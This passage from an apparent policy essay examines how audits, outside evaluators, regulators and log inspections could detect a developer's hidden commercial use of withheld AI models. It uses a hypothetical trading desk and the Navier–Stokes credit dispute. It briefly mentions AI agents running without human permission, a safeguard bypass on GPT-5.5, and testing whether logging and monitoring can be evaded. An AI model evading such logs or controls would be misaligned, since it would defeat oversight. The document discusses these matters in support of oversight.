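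The plan could include three levels of audit. Model-level audits would test what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits would cover the controls around the model, including who can use unreleased models and how the company monitors them. Governance-level audits would examine how managers make decisions and whether the company's public statements are accurate. Good policies aren't enough. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written procedures for security incidents but failed to repair known flaws before a major data breach in 2017.

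The paper is about preventing catastrophes, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, so secret trading is outside its main risk categories. A system-level auditor might still discover the trading desk while reviewing access to the withheld model, and a governance-level auditor might notice that the company's statements about its income were false. But auditors compare conduct with rules, so if no policy forbids trading with the model, an auditor who finds the desk's twelve accounts may record only that every user had permission. The board could add commercial use to the audit plan, though a board that had approved the desk would have little reason to.

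Companies in most industries audit even their high-risk areas only about once a year. A developer could use a withheld model for six months between two audits, and the second audit would catch this only if the auditors checked old logs. Gomez and colleagues also suggest quick reviews of six to eight weeks when an unexpected risk appears, and a worried engineer's report could prompt one.

Choosing an auditor means trading off independence and secrecy. The developer's own staff know its systems and can keep sensitive data inside the company, but outsiders may not trust a company to audit itself. Staff who recently designed a control also shouldn't audit it. An outside firm looks more independent, but it needs to handle the developer's secrets and may not want to upset a client that also buys its consulting services. The paper describes an in-house audit chief who brings in outside specialists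 as the most flexible option.

The public might learn nothing under any of these arrangements. Internal auditors give their findings to the board, which decides whether to publish them.

### What outside evaluators and governments can see

The outside evaluator METR had unusually broad access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR was investigating whether AI agents could start running without human knowledge or permission, not whether managers were secretly using the models to make money.

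The companies couldn't veto the public report, but each could leave silently at any time before approving the release of its confidential information. They could also redact that information, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also states on its website that developers have given it model access and tokens for its research. A developer with a secret trading desk could answer every question about its agents and leave if asked about its brokerage accounts.

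An evaluator embedded in a company can get closer to its records. A METR employee, David Rein, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such testing could show whether someone can evade the logging that a later audit would rely on. To look for trading, the evaluator would also need permission to read the finance department's requests.

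Government testing concentrates on what models can do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center versions with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these versions could show whether a model would trade well, but not whether anyone had used it to trade.

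The White House's June 2026 executive order, *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, set up a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention records of internal use. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in August but declined to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the final version includes a request for such records.

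Outside testers can have too little access even for a safety test. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand any information it needs to check that a provider complies with the AI Act, and if that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model, including its source code. A provider that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic reportedly had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $135 million.

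The AI Office could arguably use these powers to obtain usage logs, for example to check whether a developer's Model Report accurately describes how the developer uses a model. But it can investigate only possible breaches of the AI Act and systemic risks, and the act doesn't forbid trading. The office might also lack authority over a model that the developer never sells in Europe.

### Judging the purpose of a trade

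American bank regulators already use records to judge why a bank made its trades. The Volcker rule, part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, bars banks from trading on their own account for short-term profit. It allows them to hedge risks and to act as market makers, which hold shares or bonds so that customers can buy and sell when they like. A bank might buy the same bond for any of these reasons.

To separate permitted from banned trading, the regulators' 2013 version of the rule limited the bonds each market-making desk could hold to what it reasonably expected customers to want in the near term. A hedge had to reduce a specific risk that the bank could identify. The bank also couldn't pay its market makers in a way designed to reward banned trading.

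The largest banks had to calculate seven measures for each desk every day and report them every month. These covered:

- the desk's risk limits and how much of them it used
- its sensitivity to changes in prices and interest rates
- its estimated losses on a bad day
- the sources of its profits and losses
- how quickly it turned over its stock
- how long it had held each asset
- how much of its trading was with customers

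Suppose a trading desk buys bonds with a face value of $10 million from a pension fund at 99.90% of that value, then sells them to an insurer the next day at 100.10%. It makes $20,000 by serving two customers. If it instead keeps the bonds for three weeks and sells at 103%, it makes $310,000, almost all from the rise in price. A desk that made most of its money the second way would look as if it were betting on prices, but it might just have struggled to find a buyer. The regulators therefore treated the measures as grounds for further questions rather than automatic proof of a violation.

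A bank's description of a trade can also be wrong. In 2012, before banks had to comply with the rule, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives that it had described as a hedge. Examiners need records, made at the time of the trade, that show which risk it was meant to reduce, because a manager can easily invent a reason afterwards.

Evidence on the Volcker Rule's effects is mixed. *Banks as Regulated Traders* (Falato, Iercosan and Zikes, 2019), a study by Federal Reserve economists using confidential trading data, found that large American banks had significant exposure to share prices before the rule and cut it afterwards. But *The Volcker Rule and Corporate Bond Market Making in Times of Stress* (Bao, O'Hara and Zhou, 2018) found that bonds under stress became harder to trade because the affected banks did less market making. In 2017 the Federal Reserve fined Deutsche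 Bank $19.7 million for weak Volcker compliance, including gaps in its controls on market making, rather than for a particular banned trade. Regulators simplified the rule in 2019 and dropped or replaced several of the measures.

A similar system for AI developers could require every team that uses a withheld model on financial questions to state its purpose in advance, list its accounts and report any real trades. A product test can use simulated money, so a real order from a testing team would need an explanation. Developers have far fewer such teams than a large bank has trading desks, which would keep the cost down. However, the Volcker rule works because Congress first banned a type of trading, and a developer's trading desk may not be breaking any rule.

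### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Outsiders without a right to inspect may be unable to check even a specific denial. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had been working on closely related problems. Buckmaster said they had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, throughout the project.

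Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and said he got no answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. He said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used the data and wasn't accusing anyone.

OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that two famous problems had been solved. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that the proofs differ significantly. It also says it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it called this "unlikely". Smithsonian Magazine reports that the company went further the next day, telling the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's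 Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system.

The two statements could both be true. The second covers two months of one mathematician's prompts in one product, while the first covers anything the pair did with OpenAI's products. OpenAI may also have checked its records in between. Outsiders can't tell, because neither statement came with records they could examine.

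The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster said Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he was discussing who could write a new version of OpenAI's proof. No one independent has checked either account, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Messages or notes from the calls might help settle this, but computing logs wouldn't.

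Logs could give much stronger evidence of whether the drafts influenced the proof. If an employee opened the drafts, OpenAI's records of access to customer data should show it. If the agents found them, the drafts should appear in the files the agents opened or the messages they exchanged. The agents working on the problem produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 6.5 million hours to read, so an examiner would search for unusual formulas and phrases from the drafts.

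Training is the hardest route to check. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, from the anonymous newsletter Popular AI (2026), reports that OpenAI may train on content from personal Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. The examiner would therefore first establish which accounts the pair used and with what settings, as TNW also suggests. The examiner would then search the training data for every version of the model, including the newer one that OpenAI introduced partway through the effort. Finding the drafts would disprove the later denial if they came from Buckmaster's prompts in those two months. A search that found no exact match would be weaker evidence in OpenAI's favor, because de-identified or rewritten data might not contain the original wording.

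OpenAI offered to show the mathematicians all the prompts it had used. These would help show how much people guided the agents, but wouldn't reveal what was in the training data. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", a claim Buckmaster disputes. OpenAI's own account describes staff moving agents between problems, giving them the solution to an easier problem and sharing ideas between groups.

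OpenAI executives put the cost of the company's math effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An examiner would easily notice an effort of that size in the company's billing records. The twelve-person trading desk would spend far less in the same few days, so an examiner would have to search the records by purpose to find it.

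### Leaks, independence and cost

OpenAI has reason not to let an Anthropic employee read its agents' logs. A neutral examiner could run the search on OpenAI's own machines and report only whether the drafts appeared. Similar precautions could protect a developer during a wider audit. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a secure room, and limiting how long they can see sensitive material and how much of it they can retrieve.

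Examiners who read a developer's logs would learn about unreleased models, launch dates and perhaps discoveries that could move markets. A corrupt examiner could trade on that information and make the kind of secret profit the inspection was supposed to prevent. The inspectorate would need to restrict its examiners' investments and record every search they made.

Some ways of protecting secrets would defeat the purpose of the audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions and didn't inspect the sensitive evidence. That can be reasonable when both sides want to find a technical fault. But a company hiding a trading desk could give false answers, so an examiner needs to choose the sample and see the original records.

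A public inspectorate would be more independent than an evaluator that needs developers' goodwill, even if developers paid for it. National banks in the United States fund their main supervisor through compulsory fees, but they can't withdraw from an examination. However, government officials could use their access to a developer's secrets to favour a rival or pressure the company.

Records of 200 million requests, at 20 kilobytes each, would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. The loss of privacy is a bigger problem than storage, but a developer could limit it by keeping the full text for several years only for accounts used by finance staff, affiliates and owners. For everyone else, it could delete the text after a few months and keep the account, time and billing code.

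Inspections might also deter hidden use even if they never find any. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. A trader who knew an examiner might pick any request from the past year would have to disguise all of them, and would need the manager, the accountant and the broker's records to support the same story.
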